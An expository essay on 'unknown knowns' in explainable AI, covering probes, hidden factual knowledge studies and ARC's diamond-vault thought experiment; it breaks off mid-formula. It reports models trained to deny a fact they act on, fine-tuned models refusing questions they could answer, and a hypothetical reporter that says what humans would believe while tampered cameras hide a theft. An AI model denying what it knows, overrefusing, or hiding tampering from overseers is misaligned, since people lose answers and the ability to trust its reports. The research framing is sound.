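# Unknown knowns in explainable AI: what models and their users know but do not bring to light

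## What an unknown known is, and what it means for a model to know something

An unknown known is knowledge that one party has but does not reach the party who needs it. The parties may be two people, or a person and a machine. They may also be the same party, as when someone knows something without realizing it.

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. A review, *Current methods in explainable artificial intelligence and future prospects for integrative physiology*, traces the name to 2004 and the idea to 1958, when the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed transparent systems that would work in a formal language. Much of the field later moved to neural networks, which developers train on examples instead of writing rules by hand. A trained network is a very large collection of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading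 them why it gave a particular answer. An unknown known can be information that a model contains but leaves out of its answers and explanations, or something that the people who work with the model know about the data or the task but have never told anyone.

### The four cells

The phrase belongs to a table that crosses what a person knows with whether that person is aware of it.

| | Things the person knows | Things the person does not know |
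|---|---|---|
| Aware of it | Known known: your own telephone number | Known unknown: the time of the last bus, which you know you would have to look up |
| Not aware of it | Unknown known: the order of English adjectives. Native speakers say "a lovely little old house" and few have noticed that there is a rule | Unknown unknown: a slow puncture in a tyre that you have not thought of checking |

The layout follows Smithson's *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, which adapted it from a 1993 paper on medical ignorance by the philosopher Ann Kerwin. The psychologists Joseph Luft and Harrington Ingham had drawn a related grid in 1955, the Johari window, which sorts facts about a person by whether that person knows them and whether others do. American defence engineers were talking about known unknowns and unknown unknowns by the late 1960s. The terms became famous in February 2002, when Donald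 Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used three of the four to answer a question about missing evidence on Iraq. Two years later, the philosopher Slavoj Žižek added the fourth, unknown knowns, in an article on the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. He meant the beliefs and practices that people pretend not to know about, although their public values rest on them.

Rumsfeld eventually defined the fourth cell in Errol Morris's 2013 documentary *The Unknown Known*, but he gave two incompatible definitions. Early in the film, he says it covers things you think you know but turn out not to. Towards the end, he says it covers things you know without knowing that you know them. Only the later definition fits the table. The earlier one describes a mistake that Smithson calls a "false conviction" and classes as an unknown unknown. His example is a man who feels sure that he understands compound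 interest until somebody asks him to explain it.

### Three senses of the phrase

With mistakes set aside, the phrase still covers three different conditions. One is knowledge that its holder cannot put into words. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher to whom the term "tacit knowing" goes back, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd and cannot say how they do it. Another is knowledge that its holder is unaware of having, like the adjective rule. The two often go together but need not: a cyclist knows perfectly well that she can ride and still cannot describe how she keeps her balance, while a clerk may hold a fact that he could state in five words and never realise that he has it. Žižek's sense is different again, because there the holder could speak and declines to. (The social scientist Steve Rayner's "uncomfortable knowledge"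 is the version of this that turns up in organisations.)

The senses call for different remedies. A good question may be enough to bring out what the clerk knows. The cyclist will not be able to say much in answer to one, and someone who declines to acknowledge a thing may just deny it.

In both Polanyi's case and the compound-interest case, a person tries to explain something and fails. The failure shows that the man with the false conviction never had the knowledge, but it doesn't show this about the cyclist, because she can ride. So we can conclude little from a person's or model's inability to explain something until we have also checked what they can do.

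People who cannot list the edges and curves they respond to when they recognise the digit 2 can often still name the faculty they think is responsible, such as some kind of visual memory for written forms. *Not being able to say why you see a 2* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, argues that this partial explanation can be useful. It therefore rejects the use of Polanyi's point to argue that we should not expect an explanation from a neural network.

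### Whose ignorance, and who says so

Smithson, writing about unknown unknowns, argues that any claim about ignorance has to keep track of three roles: who lacks the knowledge, whom the unknown thing belongs to, and who is making the claim. B can sensibly claim that A is ignorant of something without realising it, but A cannot sensibly claim this about herself in the present tense, because she would be stating a belief that she also considers false, or identifying a gap that she is, by hypothesis, unaware of.

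Whether someone can report their own unknown knowns depends on the sense of the term. Someone who knows how to ride a bicycle but can't explain how can readily say so. But someone who knows where the spare key is without being aware of knowing it can't report this, because they would then be aware of it. Somebody else has to make the claim, and for a model this is usually a researcher with a tool for looking inside it.

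An image classifier shows how one fact can move from one cell to another. The philosopher Budding (2025) retells the case, from a 2019 study by Lapuschkin and colleagues, in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*. The classifier labelled pictures of horses correctly, but it did so by relying on a watermark that every horse picture in its training set happened to carry. The test pictures came from the same collection, so its good scores did not reveal this reliance.

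In this collection, watermarks are associated with horses, and how we categorize that unchanging fact depends on what the developer and the user know. Before anyone inspected the classifier, its internal numbers encoded the association but no person knew about it, so it was an unknown unknown for both developer and user. Inspection made it a known known for the developer. If the developer tells nobody, nothing changes from the user's perspective. But the developer, who knows both the fact and that the user is unaware of it, can truthfully call it an unknown known, meaning something already known that the user is missing. If the developer then warns that the classifier may be relying on something other than the horse, without saying what, the user has a known unknown.

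A reader's comment under Smithson's post sums this up as a rule that each group's known knowns are the other group's unknown knowns. The rule is slightly too simple, because it assumes that each side could tell what the other is missing. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) describes an AI agent that cannot tell what its user is missing. In the paper's birthday cake example, the user agrees with nearly all the rules and facts behind the agent's advice but has not noticed that it is cool outside. An onlooker sees at once that the agent should mention the temperature. The agent has no record of what the user believes, so it cannot pick out that fact from everything else it could mention. The paper proposes building this record from the conversation. Whatever the user asserts or corrects is treated as shared from then on, and later explanations can skip it.

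Sometimes the missing fact is about the user. *From Defense to Advocacy* (2026) applies the Johari window to privacy and calls attributes that an algorithm has inferred about people, but that they don't know themselves, the "Blind Spot". As inference improves, attributes that were unknown to both the person and the algorithm move into the Blind Spot.

### How writers on AI use the phrase

The term "unknown knowns" is rare in the literature on explainable AI, and no paper there seems to have adopted it. Two papers on language models, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) and *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023), include unknown knowns in a quadrant but study how models deal with questions they cannot answer. The idea mostly appears under other names. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, uses the term "dark knowledge", which includes what machines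 know and humans do not, what humans know and machines do not, and what neither knows. Only the first two could be unknown knowns.

The related term "unknown unknowns" has a settled technical meaning. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) defines a model's known unknowns as the errors it makes with low confidence, and its unknown unknowns as the errors it makes with high confidence. In its example, a classifier is trained on pictures in which all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. Because colour separates the two groups perfectly, the classifier may learn only colour and then label a white dog a cat with high confidence.

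Confidence scores are no help in finding such errors, so the method of Lakkaraju and colleagues brings in an outside judge, which they call an oracle, who can supply the true label at a cost. It starts from the cases that the model has confidently assigned to some class *c* and sorts them into groups with similar features and similar confidence. An algorithm then decides, query by query, which group to sample next, balancing groups that have already yielded errors against groups it has hardly touched. Each query on a case *x* earns

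u(x) = 1[o(x) ≠ c] − γ · cost(x),

where o(x) is the oracle's label, the bracket counts 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right, and γ sets how heavily the cost weighs. The aim is to earn as much as possible within a fixed number of queries.

The white dog example shows the difference between an unknown known and an unknown unknown. The dog's whiskers and the shape of its nose were in the input and would have been enough to tell it from a cat, but the classifier had not learned to use them. A model doesn't know something just because the information was in its input. Correcting an unknown unknown requires information from outside, whereas with an unknown known, the model or its user already has the information and the task is to communicate it.

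Explanations can make confident errors worse. *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (2020) studies systems that learn by querying a human supervisor about the cases they are least sure of, and explain their predictions as they do so. After 140 rounds on synthetic data built to contain confident errors, such a system was still querying around the clusters it already knew and had ignored the rest. The supervisor therefore saw explanations that left out the regions where the model did badly, and had good reason to overestimate it.

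### Explanations, activations and probes

An explanation in this field involves a person who receives it, a thing to be explained and some material to explain it with. For example, "The bank's model refused the loan mainly because of the applicant's short employment record" uses an input to explain a decision. A language model can write such a sentence itself, or a separate method can compute which inputs mattered. Neither kind of explanation is guaranteed to be faithful, that is, to report what actually produced the output. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a literature review, adopts a definition of explainability that starts from "a certain audience". This fits Smithson's roles, because an account that tells an engineer everything may leave the loan applicant no better informed.

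Researchers examine a model's activations to find information it holds but does not express in its output. A language model splits its input into words or pieces of words and turns each piece into a list of numbers, called a vector. A sequence of layers then transforms these vectors, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next word. The vectors in between are the activations. They change with the input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

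A probe is a small classifier that reads activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers the difference between true and false statements. She runs a few thousand labelled statements through it, records the activation vector *h* at one layer each time, and fits a formula such as

p = σ(w · h + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means choosing *w* and *b* so that p comes out near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. If the formula also works on statements that played no part in the fitting, then that layer carries information that tracks the labels, in a form simple enough for a weighted sum to pick out.

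### Three tests for holding a fact

There are three common grounds for saying that a model holds a fact, and they can come apart.

The prompt test is the easiest to apply. A model passes if it states the fact in reply to some prompt, so the test doesn't require access to the model's internals. Passing is good evidence that the model knows the fact, provided the prompt did not give the answer away, but failing is weak evidence that it doesn't, because there is always another wording that nobody has tried.

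Under the probe test, a model knows a fact if a probe can read it from the model's activations. This test can detect knowledge that no prompt has brought out, but passing it shows only that the information is present. The model may never use the information, and the probe may have picked up something merely correlated with the fact. The second problem is worst when researchers have no labels to train the probe on. Contrast-consistent search, a method for that situation, assumes that knowledge is consistent, so a statement and its negation should receive opposite verdicts. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, a paper from DeepMind, proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the same condition. In its experiments, unsupervised methods like this one tended to find the most prominent feature in the activations, which may have nothing to do with truth.

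In the intervention test, a researcher alters the model's internal representation of the fact and checks whether the output changes to match. This is the most demanding of the three tests because it shows that the model uses the information. It is also the hardest to carry out cleanly, since the edit may disturb other things in the model.

Tests of whether a model knows something can disagree. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained language models to act on a particular fact but deny it when asked. The prompt test comes out negative when the models are asked about the fact directly. But their other answers depend on the fact, and an intervention would expose that dependence. Someone who relied on questioning alone would wrongly conclude that the models did not have the information.

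### Whether "know" is the right word

Budding offers the most careful defence of saying that language models know things, and this defence relies on the intervention test. It adopts the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge, which places tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if the rule is written down inside it, as in a database that contains "Paris is the capital of France". It merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour happens to match. For example, a network that tells cats from dogs conforms equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils, and its answers alone may not show which rule it uses. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule is not written down but some structure inside the system produces the behaviour the rule describes.

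Davies set three constraints. Budding explains them with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

- Semantic description: the inputs and outputs must mean something. Sentences do.
- Causal systematicity: one internal mechanism must handle all the prompts about the Eiffel Tower, however they are worded, and another all those about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would give the same answers and fail this constraint.
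- Syntactic structure: inputs about the same thing must share some property that steers them to the same mechanism.

Davies himself thought that neural networks fail the last constraint. The word "coffee" produces one pattern of numbers in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee", so the two patterns have no single shared property that could guide the processing. Budding replies that the constraint is stricter than necessary. Modern language models place words of similar meaning close together in vector space, and this closeness may be enough to make a model process similar inputs in similar ways.

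The evidence for causal systematicity comes from experiments that Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They corrupted a model's activations until it could no longer complete a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", then restored them bit by bit to see which ones recovered the right answer. The results pointed to certain middle layers, which appear to work like a lookup table that takes a vector for the subject and returns a vector for its properties. They then edited an entry to place the tower in Rome. The model's answers changed for the edited sentence and mostly for its paraphrases, while unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. This pattern is what we would expect if the model used one mechanism for many wordings rather than memorising each sentence separately.

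Budding rightly calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to paraphrases, some also changed other facts, and the model, GPT-J, was an early one. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits in other places worked about as well, so the tracing step may not show where a fact is stored, and a fact may be spread over several layers. This weakens the claim about location more than the claim that the model holds the fact. Another weakness is that the evidence for the relaxed third constraint is indirect and comes largely from the same kind of editing experiment as the evidence for the second.

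Even if the argument succeeds, it does not by itself establish an unknown known. Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense is knowledge that an observer cannot simply read off from the system's workings, whereas in Polanyi's sense it is knowledge that the holder cannot express. A model that answers "Paris" whenever anyone asks about the Eiffel Tower has tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, but its answers already give users that knowledge. The argument does provide a standard for saying that a model "holds" knowledge, which requires more than matching behaviour. Budding also points to a 2022 paper by Nardi Lam, which proposes that explainable AI should aim to identify and describe knowledge of this kind.

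People may not always be able to describe what a model knows. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) considers the set of a machine's concepts, C_M, and the set of human concepts, C_H. People could learn some of the concepts that only the machine has, C_M \ C_H, with effort or a good translation. The paper calls those that nobody could translate "alien concepts". Research into the inner workings of models has to assume that few or none of these matter much to what the models do, and the paper states that this assumption is a conjecture.

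One objection is that "know" is only a figure of speech here. On the traditional view, knowing something requires a justified true belief and a grasp of the concepts in it. To know the capital of France, for example, one needs some idea of what a capital is. Tacit states may not involve such concepts. They may not be beliefs either, since their holder is often unaware of them and can use them only for narrow purposes, such as forming sentences. Budding leaves the dispute open and keeps the word because of its role in explaining behaviour.

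That is probably enough for explainable AI. A doctor or loan officer who needs a piece of information gains nothing from learning that the model containing it does not, strictly speaking, believe it. But the objection exposes a gap. Knowledge has to be true, and none of the three tests checks for truth, so someone still has to check the information against a source outside the model. After the edit, the model of Meng and colleagues gave Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower under many wordings because of an identifiable change inside it, so it would pass both the prompt test and the intervention test for something false.

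## Facts a language model can recognise but does not state

Factual questions are easier to check because their correct answers are already recorded. Researchers can compare the recorded answers with a model's answers and with what a probe finds in its activations, and look for facts that the probe finds but the model's answers leave out.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. The researchers asked it which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name, and the model usually answered "BMW". In 1,000 attempts it sometimes answered "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses". Yet a probe on the model's activations scored "Volvo Buses" above every other candidate.

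### Scoring a list of answers

Asking a model a question once is a crude way to measure what it knows. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so asking again may produce a different answer. Greedy decoding removes the randomness by taking the most probable token (a word or piece of a word) at every step, but it can still miss the answer with the highest overall probability.

Gekhman and colleagues look at a whole list of candidate answers instead. A scoring function uses the model to give each candidate a number, which should be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. They pair every correct candidate with every wrong one and define the model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that scoring function, as

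K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

A tie counts as a failure. The full definition also averages K over different wordings of the question. If K is exactly 1, so that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, the model has full knowledge of the fact.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the list has two correct answers and three wrong ones. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. The scores here are invented.

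| Candidate | Correct? | Score from the model's output | Score from its activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Yes | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| The city of Canberra | Yes | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Sydney | No | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Melbourne | No | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Perth | No | 0.01 | 0.10 |

When the answers are scored from the model's output, "Canberra" scores above Melbourne and Perth but below Sydney, and "The city of Canberra" scores above only Perth. Three of the six pairs are in the right order, so K = 0.5. Scoring from the activations puts five pairs in the right order, so K = 0.83. The model falls short of full knowledge by either measure, because Sydney still scores above "The city of Canberra". K is 67% higher when measured from the activations than from the output.

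An external scoring function uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to output tokens, while an internal one may also use the model's activations. *Inside-Out* says that a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function achieves a higher average K than every external function, by a margin too large to attribute to chance.

### What the comparison found

The study covered Gemma and two other open models of similar size, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. It used about 1,700 questions of four kinds: whom a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues chose these because they are hard to guess. A model might guess a capital city by luck, since there are only about 200, but it is unlikely to guess someone's spouse. Each question also has one clear answer, whereas "Where was she born?"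 could be answered with a town or a country.

For each question, the researchers collected the model's greedy answer and 1,000 randomly sampled ones. The model did not produce the recorded answer for 64% of the questions, so they added it to the candidates in those cases. A larger model from another family, Qwen2.5 14B, then marked each candidate as right or wrong. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers estimated that at least nine in ten of the answers it marked correct were correct.

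They tried three external scores:

- the probability that the model writes the candidate in reply to the question;
- the same probability adjusted for length, since long answers otherwise score low merely for being long;
- the probability that the model calls the candidate correct when a prompt shows it the question and the candidate together.

The internal score came from a linear probe, which they trained on 2,000 other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

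The probe achieved a higher average K than any of the external scores for all three models and all four kinds of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, but it was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. The Volvo case had two correct candidates and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and a wrong candidate. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, compared with five for the request to check the candidate, three for the plain probability and two for the length-adjusted probability.

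Asking the model to check a candidate answer was the best external method throughout, and it explains Llama's small gap. These models can therefore confirm some facts that they fail to write themselves. This is useful because anyone can try a checking prompt without access to the model's activations.

In some cases, the model recognised an answer it never produced, which Gekhman and colleagues compare to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the recorded answer to the list, and the probe ranked it above every wrong answer for 9% of all questions. The figure fell to 7.2% when they also required the model to give the recorded answer a probability below 1%.

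Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, and choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%. When the recorded answer was always included among the candidates, the probe's choice was right 32.0% of the time, but a user who could add the recorded answer would not need to ask. Users therefore cannot yet get most of the possible improvement. They might be able to when the possible answers form a short list, such as the world's bus manufacturers, because a program could run the probe on every name.

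### Why the right answer loses

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, study the moment when a model begins a wrong answer. They distinguish "read", whether a decoder can pick out the right answer's first token from the middle layers, from "write", whether that token ranks first at the last layer. Their main experiments used eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and 500 questions per model from the PopQA dataset. With a trained probe, they could read the right token in 27% to 31% of the failures.

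A model gives every token a raw score, or logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. What decides the outcome is the margin

M = z(right token) − z(strongest rival),

where z is the logit at the last layer. If M is negative, the rival wins, even if a probe could find the right token earlier on.

Ruscio and Thompson changed the margin directly by editing the last activation vector in each failed case. They raised the part that points towards the right token to the level typical of the model's correct answers. The right token then ranked first in 83% to 92% of failures, while a random change of the same size almost never helped. In five further models from the Qwen3 family, the success rate ranged from 47% for the smallest to 85% for the largest.

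This shows that stronger support for the right token is usually enough to get it written. But the method can't be used to correct mistakes, because whoever applies it must already know the right answer. Even when the answer started correctly, all of it was right in only 30% to 38% of cases. Failures in which the logit lens, a decoder that applies the model's own last step to its middle layers, could read the right token were no easier to repair than the others. When the researchers matched pairs of failures with similar starting margins, the readable one recovered less often in all eight models, although in three of them the difference could have been chance. So the model had not necessarily come close to giving an answer just because the lens could read it.

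In 67% to 82% of failures, the model's average state already favoured the wrong token that it went on to produce, and this preference tended to be stronger for tokens that are more common in ordinary text. Yet when Ruscio and Thompson removed the component associated with frequency, they recovered only 2% to 5% of the right tokens.

The prompt also affected whether the models answered correctly. Each model had between 18 and 45 cases where it answered a question correctly with one layout or instruction line but failed with another. Copying activations from the successful run into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the network, recovered the right token in 56% to 89% of cases, against 0% to 12% when the activations came from a successful run on a different question. The samples are small, but the large contrast fits the point that a failed prompt is weak evidence that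 a model doesn't know the answer.

### Estimating what a model has not yet produced

Researchers can also estimate unstated knowledge without looking inside the model. If you repeatedly ask a model to list theorems, the Pythagorean theorem will come up often, while some others will appear only once in thousands of answers. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) use these rare items to estimate how many more the model knows but hasn't listed. Their method, KnowSum, adapts one that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. If an ecologist has seen many species only once, there are probably many others she hasn't seen at all. The statisticians Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted applied the same idea to Shakespeare's vocabulary in 1976.

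KnowSum sends a model the same prompt many times and throws out invalid items with the help of an outside source. It then merges different names for the same thing and counts how often each item occurred. If n₁ items occurred once, n₂ occurred twice and so on, the estimated number of new items in further sampling is

unseen = h₁n₁ + h₂n₂ + … + h_k n_k,

with h_s = −(−t)^s · P(Bin(k, 1/(t+1)) ≥ s).

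Here t is the size of the further sample relative to the existing one, and Bin(k, p) is the number of heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The cut-off k leaves out items that occur very often, since they carry little information about the rare ones. The weights alternate between positive and negative, and the coin-toss term shrinks the later ones to keep the total from varying wildly.

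Suppose a model names 40 theorems once and 20 theorems twice, and we want to estimate how many new ones would appear if we doubled the sample. Doubling means t = 1, which with k = 2 gives two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of at least one head is 3/4 and the chance of two heads is 1/4, so h₁ = 0.75 and h₂ = −0.25. The estimate is 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 20 = 25 new theorems. The 60 theorems already seen would be about 71% of the estimated total of 85.

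Li and colleagues asked each of nine models for 20 theorems at a time, 30,000 times, and for 50 human diseases at a time, 3,000 times. They checked the names against sources such as Wikipedia and the Disease Ontology, a standard catalogue. GPT-3.5 produced more valid theorems than GPT-4o (868 versus 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 versus 1,189). Models typically expressed 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge, though individual results ranged from 10% for one model on biomedical questions to 100% for another on diseases.

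There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. Li and colleagues tested the estimator by hiding part of their data and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but they covered at most three times as many answers as the estimator had seen, while the published totals extrapolate to a hundred times as many. The estimates level off by then, but they also become more uncertain the further they extrapolate.

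The other problem is the meaning of "unexpressed". A theorem that would turn up only after another million answers to "list some theorems" may come out at once if a user asks about its topic, so its absence from the sample doesn't show that the model can't produce it. In the biomedical test, each model answered 340 questions, and the estimate covers what it would have got right on further questions of the same sort. A low percentage there mostly reflects how little of medicine 340 questions cover. KnowSum also counts names, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that naming a theorem isn't the same as understanding it.

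Rare correct answers do seem to reflect something in the model, though. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) Llama-3.1-8B on 800 medical terms and their codes in the Human Phenotype Ontology, such as ataxia and HP:0001251. Before this training, they sampled 50 answers per term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of a code if at least one answer was right. Fifty random guesses among the ontology's 18,961 codes would include the right one for about one term in 380.

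After 20 passes through the training data, the model gave the right code for 98.4% of the terms it had latent knowledge of and 69.7% of the others. It needed 2.9 passes on average to learn a code when it had latent knowledge of it, and 11.4 when it did not. Common terms might be easier to learn, so Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi allowed for how often the terms and codes appear in the medical literature. The model still learned codes about 2.7 times as fast when it had latent knowledge of them, which is hard to explain if the early correct answers were just lucky. But the literature is only a stand-in for the text Meta trained the model on, so familiarity may account for some of the difference.

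One experiment tested whether training a model on some facts brings out others. After training on 400 terms from a catalogue of gene functions, the model learned the codes of only 5.8% of a further set of unseen terms. It was more likely to learn a code where it had latent knowledge.

### Refusing to answer known questions

A model may also fail to state a fact because its developers have taught it to be careful. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses "unknown knowns" for things that an assistant doesn't know it knows. It adapts the table of known and unknown knowledge in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) to score an assistant's behaviour. A question counts as an unknown known if the assistant refuses to answer it although it had earlier shown that it could.

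To find out what Llama-2-7b-chat could answer, researchers asked it each question from TriviaQA, a large set of quiz questions, ten times. They counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. By this standard, the model knew the answers to 45% of the 11,313 test questions. For training, they paired each known question with one of the model's own correct answers and every other question with a fixed refusal sentence.

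Telling the model to reply "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer produced an acceptable response to 67% of the questions, counting both correct answers and justified refusals. Fine-tuning on the new dataset raised this to 75% and left only 6% of questions with a wrong answer. But the fine-tuned model refused to answer 19.24% of all test questions although it knew the answer, which is about 43% of the questions it knew.

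Cheng and colleagues reduced the damage with preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The pairs ranked a correct answer above a refusal for known questions, and a refusal above a wrong answer for unknown ones. With one such method, the model got back many of its correct answers, which rose from 29% to 39% of questions, but it also guessed more often, and justified refusals fell from 46% to 39%.

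The ten-out-of-ten rule probably understates how often the training made the model withhold correct answers. A question that the model got right nine times out of ten counted as unknown, so the training taught the model to refuse it and the scoring then treated the refusal as justified, though a user might well have preferred the answer. When Cheng and colleagues lowered the threshold, the model answered more questions correctly but gave fewer acceptable responses overall. The best threshold may differ between low-stakes uses, such as a pub quiz, and high-stakes ones, such as a pharmacy.

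Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found the same problem in LLaMA-3-8B, a newer model than Llama 2. They explain it by distinguishing between two kinds of factual error. Asked to complete a sentence about an obscure person's birthplace, a model may name a city that has no particular connection with that person, which they call an unassociated hallucination. Asked where Barack Obama was born, it may answer Chicago because his name and that city often occur together in its training data, which they call an associated hallucination.

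They trained the model to refuse on 1,000 unassociated errors and to keep its answers on 1,000 facts it had right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors. It refused only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it had answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, the model still refused only 33% of new questions that had led to such errors.

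### How far to trust the probes

These refusal results are discouraging for attempts to detect errors from activations. Cheang and colleagues measured detection with AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen correct answer a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. On LLaMA, probes scored 0.91 to 0.93 when the errors were unassociated and 0.58 to 0.69 when they were associated. The pattern was the same on Mistral.

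One study concludes that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true. If so, a detector that relies on activations will miss errors the model makes while recalling something about the subject. These associated errors made up 14% of all responses for the most popular subjects, which people probably ask about more, and 1% for the least popular.

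The way Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors may exaggerate their overlap with correct answers. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence, measured how much the model's output changed, and counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. This selects errors that resemble correct answers in at least one respect. They acknowledge this, and point out that altering other parts of the network gave similar results for correct answers and associated errors. That supports their explanation, although the contrast might be less stark with a different threshold.

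*Inside-Out* predates this criticism but partly answers it. Gekhman and colleagues warned that a probe which sorts single statements into true and false may be detecting the model's uncertainty. Their own probe compares several answers to the same question. The subject is equally familiar whichever answer the probe is scoring, so familiarity alone can't rank "Volvo Buses" above "BMW". They also trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, with one right and one wrong answer to each, so that it couldn't succeed just by recognising which topics the model knew.

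The two results are therefore compatible. A probe may be poor at classifying "Chicago" as an error when given only that answer, but still rank "Honolulu" above it when given both. A direct test would be to add the right answers to the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues collected and measure how often a probe ranks the right answers first.

The probe could also have learned the answers from its own training data, in which case we could not use its results to learn anything about the model. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by removing test questions from that data. For marriages, they also removed reversed pairs, because a record of whom Anna married also shows whom her husband married.

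However, the probe could have learned what right answers tend to look like. Ruscio and Thompson tested for a problem of this kind by training a second probe in the same way, but with randomly chosen answers marked as correct. With this probe, 10% to 15% of failures still counted as readable, compared with 27% to 31% with the real one. So a third to a half of the raw rate could come from the procedure alone, and the rest is better evidence that the model holds the answer.

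The comparison in *Inside-Out* also favours the probe in one respect, because the probe learned from 2,000 labelled examples and the external scores used none. The definition of hidden knowledge requires an internal score to beat every possible external one, but the study tested only three. A better checking prompt, or a model fine-tuned on the same examples to judge answers, might close some of the 40% gap, and less of the model's knowledge would then count as hidden.

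The most serious difficulty for practical use is that different methods give conflicting results about which facts a model knows. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, compared methods for finding gaps in a model's knowledge, using the same model, questions and prompt for each. In the worst case, the methods' decisions were consistent only 7% of the time. Individual methods were also unstable, and shuffling the answer options alone could reduce a method's agreement with itself to around 40%.

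Ruscio and Thompson found a milder version of this. Their trained probe and two other decoders each counted between 23% and 43% of a model's failures as readable, but all three agreed on only 10% to 16%. So an average over hundreds of questions can be fairly stable while the result for any one question depends on the decoder. For this reason, Ruscio and Thompson avoid saying that a model "knows" an answer and report only which decoder could read it.

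## A thought experiment: a model that knows the cameras were tampered with

Gekhman and colleagues knew their probe was right about the Volvo B58 because they already had the correct answer. For many questions, no person has the answer, though the model might. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report what it knows in such cases. They explore the problem with an imaginary vault.

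The vault holds a diamond, a camera and security machinery too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates it for her. The system is built around a predictor, a model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they would approve of.

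Some actions lead to good footage even though the diamond is stolen. They might let a thief leave a fake on the pedestal, or feed the camera a false picture. The search would count these as successes. But the predictor could hardly predict what a hijacked camera would show without accounting for the hijacking. So the predictor has information the owner needs, but the video it outputs leaves that information out.

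Christiano and colleagues list signs of knowledge rather than defining "know". One sign is that some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact and the model predicts better because of it, which is close to the intervention test. They accept that more cameras would help for a while, but they don't want safety to depend on an owner installing sensors faster than her AI system can find ways around them.

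### Two reporters with the same score

Developers could attach a second component to the predictor, a reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They could train it on easy cases, such as ones where a weak AI operated the vault and any tampering was clumsy enough for a person to notice. They would hope that the reporter also answers honestly when the tampering is too clever for people to see.

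Training could produce at least two very different reporters:

- The **direct translator** works out the answer from what the predictor represents. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator checks whether any point inside the vault contains the diamond.
- The **human simulator** takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor. It then works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

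The cases below are invented. The question is always whether the diamond is in the room.

| Case | Footage | Judge's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody comes in | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief carries it off | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Training: a thief tapes a photo over the lens, crookedly, and takes it | Photo with a visible edge | No | No | No |
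| After training: a thief replaces the camera's signal and takes it | Diamond | (would be Yes) | No | Yes |

To score a reporter R, compare its answers with the judge's:

L(R) = Σ ℓ(R(x), J(x)),

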